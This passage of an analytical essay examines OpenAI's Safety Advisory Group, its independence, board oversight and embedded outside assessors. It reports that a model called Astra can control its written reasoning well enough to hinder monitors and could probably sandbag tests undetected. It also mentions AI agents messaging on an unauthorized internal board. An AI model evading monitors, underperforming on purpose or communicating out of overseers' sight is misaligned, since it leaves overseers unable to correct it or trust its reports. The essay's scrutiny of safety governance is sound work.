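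Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, but Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra is much better at controlling that reasoning. When asked to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI also found that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately did badly on a test.

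That last finding affects the SAG because the group relies on test scores to decide which thresholds a model has crossed. For models that can hide their abilities, the 2025 framework suggests using test methods that counter this or assuming a higher score. OpenAI describes no such adjustment in its account of the self-improvement tests, where a low score meant fewer requirements. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on these tests, and it hid its abilities only when testers told it to.

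OpenAI argues in its defense that the model's good behavior is the main safeguard and monitoring is a second layer. It also says that monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more. In one set of sabotage tests, the most sensitive such monitor missed almost nothing, although the system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm. In the released product, the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

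Reasonable people could disagree about whether all this "sufficiently minimizes" the risk. The SAG exists to answer such questions, but OpenAI has published very little about how the group answered this one. The posts of 18 August and 1 September attribute every decision to "we". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that its internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Presumably the SAG recommended release and Leadership agreed, but OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, any conditions attached to it or any disagreement among the members.

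The group's view is clearer for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September. The SAG found enough evidence to recommend classifying both as below Critical in cybersecurity. On the test built from recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5% and Luna solved none of the tasks. OpenAI released both with the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

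OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and evaluations, despite its 2025 rule to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August, it wrote that this work already met its new requirements.

One possible way to reconcile this with the rule is that Astra did not formally reach Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards were in place. That reading would be generous, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High only because it could not rule High out. If it had applied the same approach to Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August. Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, though in its own post that day the company said only that Astra "may" be.

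The better defense is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the new controls, and that OpenAI specified them as work continued. On 7 August, it listed the controls: isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra. It then allowed only work that met the new requirements. This fits the purpose of the rule fairly well. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with what it did. The closest thing is its 1 September post, where it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. Those goals include no measure of how robust the prevention must be or how rapid the detection and containment.

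OpenAI also appears to have released Astra without first publishing the revised framework it had expected to have by that stage. It had not promised the framework by then, so it broke no rule. But this meant OpenAI was working out the requirements for its most dangerous model while preparing to release it, and the SAG had to judge the safeguards without a published standard for that level.

### Recorded refusals and overrulings

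There is no publicly known case in which the SAG advised against a release or Leadership overruled the group. OpenAI released the model in every case above. The delays to gpt-oss and Astra are the closest to a refusal, but OpenAI has not attributed either delay to the SAG.

The count of zero recorded objections is weak evidence that the group never objects. If the group sent a model back for better safeguards, outsiders would see only an ordinary delay, and the objection would be resolved by the time OpenAI published a system card. If the group blocked a model permanently, OpenAI would probably not publish a system card for it.

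## How independent the group is

The SAG's members work for OpenAI, and the chief executive or a delegate chooses them, so the group isn't independent in the way an outside regulator is. It could still be independent in a weaker sense if members are free to reach conclusions that Leadership dislikes, if Leadership has to act on those conclusions, or if outsiders can check them.

### Can members judge freely?

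Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can remove a critic by not renewing the term, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require leadership to give a reason. Members are also leaders elsewhere in the company, so the chief executive has power over their main jobs. Because OpenAI doesn't publish the membership, outsiders can't tell whether any members run the products they review.

Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The framework contains no similar rule for members of the SAG. OpenAI accepted the rule for directors so that the attorneys general would not block its restructuring in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI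 Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states won.

The framework asks the group to recommend the least disruptive measure that still reduces the risk of severe harm. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) add in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that asking for undisruptive recommendations steers the group toward mild advice. But because the measure must still reduce the risk, this is a fairly normal instruction to give a safety committee.

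The main argument for using insiders is that they know the systems and can see evidence that OpenAI would not show to outsiders. The framework also lets the SAG, rather than Leadership, decide whether to have independent experts review that evidence.

Other dangerous industries often protect this kind of judgment with a senior risk officer and internal auditors, who help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for such arrangements in the published policies of twelve AI companies. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. Three others, not including OpenAI, got 25% for mentioning something close to one, so the SAG's rotating chair apparently earned no credit. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

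The group also needs staff who are willing to bring it bad news. In their October 2026 letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company
- avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor
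- reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups

They didn't criticize the SAG, and they remembered OpenAI as a place where they had been able to disagree openly.

The three also responded to accusations against them. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was working out its policies for that investigation as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them. Balesni had discussed work on joint commitments between AI companies with board members and senior executives, and believed they supported it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove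 that access. Wang also opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

This account comes from one side and doesn't establish whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. But even a justified dismissal can deter other employees from speaking up if they don't know which rule their colleagues broke. The SAG would then be less likely to hear about problems, even if its own members felt free to speak.

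### Does anyone have to follow the group's advice?

OpenAI's leadership doesn't have to follow the group's recommendations. Coggins and colleagues examined this in detail using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and under what conditions. For example, a football lets people play a game, but only if they can find it and know how to play.

In the version they used, a policy can "demand" or "refuse" an action, and people can't work around either. It can also "request", "encourage" or "discourage" an action, which people can work around, or simply "allow" it. The researchers applied these labels to the framework's provisions on Leadership, the SAG and the SSC. Most of their labels hold up against the text, but some go too far:

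| Provision | Label from Coggins and colleagues | Fit with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations | Allows rejection | Accurate |
| Leadership can decide without the SAG | Allows Leadership to bypass risk evaluations; refuses the SAG any power to block this | Accurate about the SAG, but a separate rule requires automated tests of every covered model |
| The SSC oversees Leadership's decisions | Requests accountability | Fair, since the committee "can" review a decision but doesn't have to |
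| The board may reverse a decision | Requests intervention when necessary | "Allows" would be closer: the board has the power and may choose not to use it |
| OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" ratings | Encourages the release of "medium" models | Too strong: the framework permits these releases without urging them |

The broadest conclusion Coggins and colleagues draw is that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation because it demands nothing. But OpenAI wrote that models with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, which is a demand in any ordinary sense. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written rule could demand anything, since a law is also only text until someone enforces it.

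They are right to ask who would enforce it, though. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for that law, leaves out the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If California enforces only that document, OpenAI's leadership could probably bypass the SAG without breaking the law.

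People at OpenAI have disagreed about skipping safety reviews before. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She was probably talking about the Deployment Safety Board, not the SAG. In her account, Altman cited the lawyers' approval as the reason the model could skip review, whereas the current framework would let the chief executive skip the SAG without anyone's approval.

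There is still a decent case for a group that only advises. When one person makes the decision, everyone knows who is responsible, whereas a committee with a veto can spread responsibility so widely that no member feels it. Committee members might also face more pressure to approve a launch than advisers would.

The framework also makes it awkward for Leadership to ignore the group's advice. The group's recommendations are recorded and employees can ask for a summary, so much of the company might find out if the chief executive overruled the group. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct the violations it confirms. The board can reverse Leadership's decisions.

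These protections are weaker than they sound. The exception for highly sensitive information could easily cover summaries about the most dangerous models. The framework doesn't specify who investigates a reported violation, so a complaint about Leadership might go to people who report to Leadership. Overruling the SAG also doesn't count as a violation.

OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training runs include vetoes, so the company evidently considers them workable. The leaders who would hold those vetoes are also insiders, so giving the SAG a veto wouldn't by itself make the group independent. But it would force Leadership to persuade the group, or replace its members, before releasing a model the group considered unsafe.

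### How strong is the board's check?

Because the SAG is advisory, the board is the only body inside OpenAI that can stop the chief executive. Coggins and colleagues doubted the board's independence because they believed that Altman co-led the SSC. They cited OpenAI's May 2024 announcement, which named Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the committee's leaders.

Zico Kolter now chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which rules out Altman as chair. Not For Private Gain describes the committee as made up entirely of part-time board members, so Altman presumably no longer belongs to it.

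The agreements gave the SSC considerably more power than the Preparedness Framework describes:

- The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release.
- Its chair can observe meetings of the company's board.
- The company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.

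The committee has used some of this authority, though it has never publicly stopped a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information before a "final review" had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

This testimony is the best public evidence that anyone overseeing OpenAI's releases can slow them down. It also suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, which the framework doesn't require. But the public record doesn't show which models it delayed, for how long, or what the SAG had recommended. The committee may have been stricter than the SAG, delaying releases the SAG had already approved, or it may have been backing up the SAG's objections.

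Not For Private Gain found several reasons for concern about the committee in its September 2026 review:

- There was no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive.
- Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet named one.
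- Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.
- OpenAI had not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The lack of staff is probably the most serious of these problems. The framework lets the SSC demand reports from Leadership, but a part-time committee has to know what to ask for. OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized internal message board since May, before the Hugging Face attack, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation only after the attack.

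It is also unclear whether OpenAI sees safety as the nonprofit's job. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research and may have been speaking loosely, but his description fits poorly with an arrangement in which a nonprofit committee is supposed to overrule the company on safety.

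### Can outsiders check the group's work?

Outsiders can read the rules the SAG is meant to follow, but they have a much harder time telling whether it does. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The median score for governance was just 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. The 55-point gap was the largest in any part of the study, which suggests that AI companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other. The researchers sensibly explain the gap by noting that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for measuring AI risks are still new.

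The study covers only what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. The researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. But they found that vague and discretionary wording made it hard for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard has the same problem.

OpenAI has since let some outsiders further in. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". By 22 September, the company had published principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organizations:

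| Assessor | Task | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a separate test of OpenAI's monitors is planned |
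| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work |

None of these tasks includes reviewing the SAG's recommendations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the assessments concentrate on training and internal use. The assessments could still affect the SAG indirectly. For instance, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often missed deception, the SAG would have reason to distrust any Safeguards Report that relied on those tests.

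There is good reason to start reviewing a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A SAG review shortly before release has the same limitation.

The assessors have a more direct link to the SSC. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that disagreements over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the SSC, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. This gives the SSC information that Leadership hasn't filtered, although OpenAI still decides what Transluce sees.

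The public will get less information, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can still report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

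Critics thought the program fell well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of assessors, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from a stronger promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI has kept the pledge so far.

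OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

The rules on conversations with staff could matter most for the SAG, because its recommendations are internal. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that Leadership had overruled the SAG, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report that the SAG had been overruled without other evidence.
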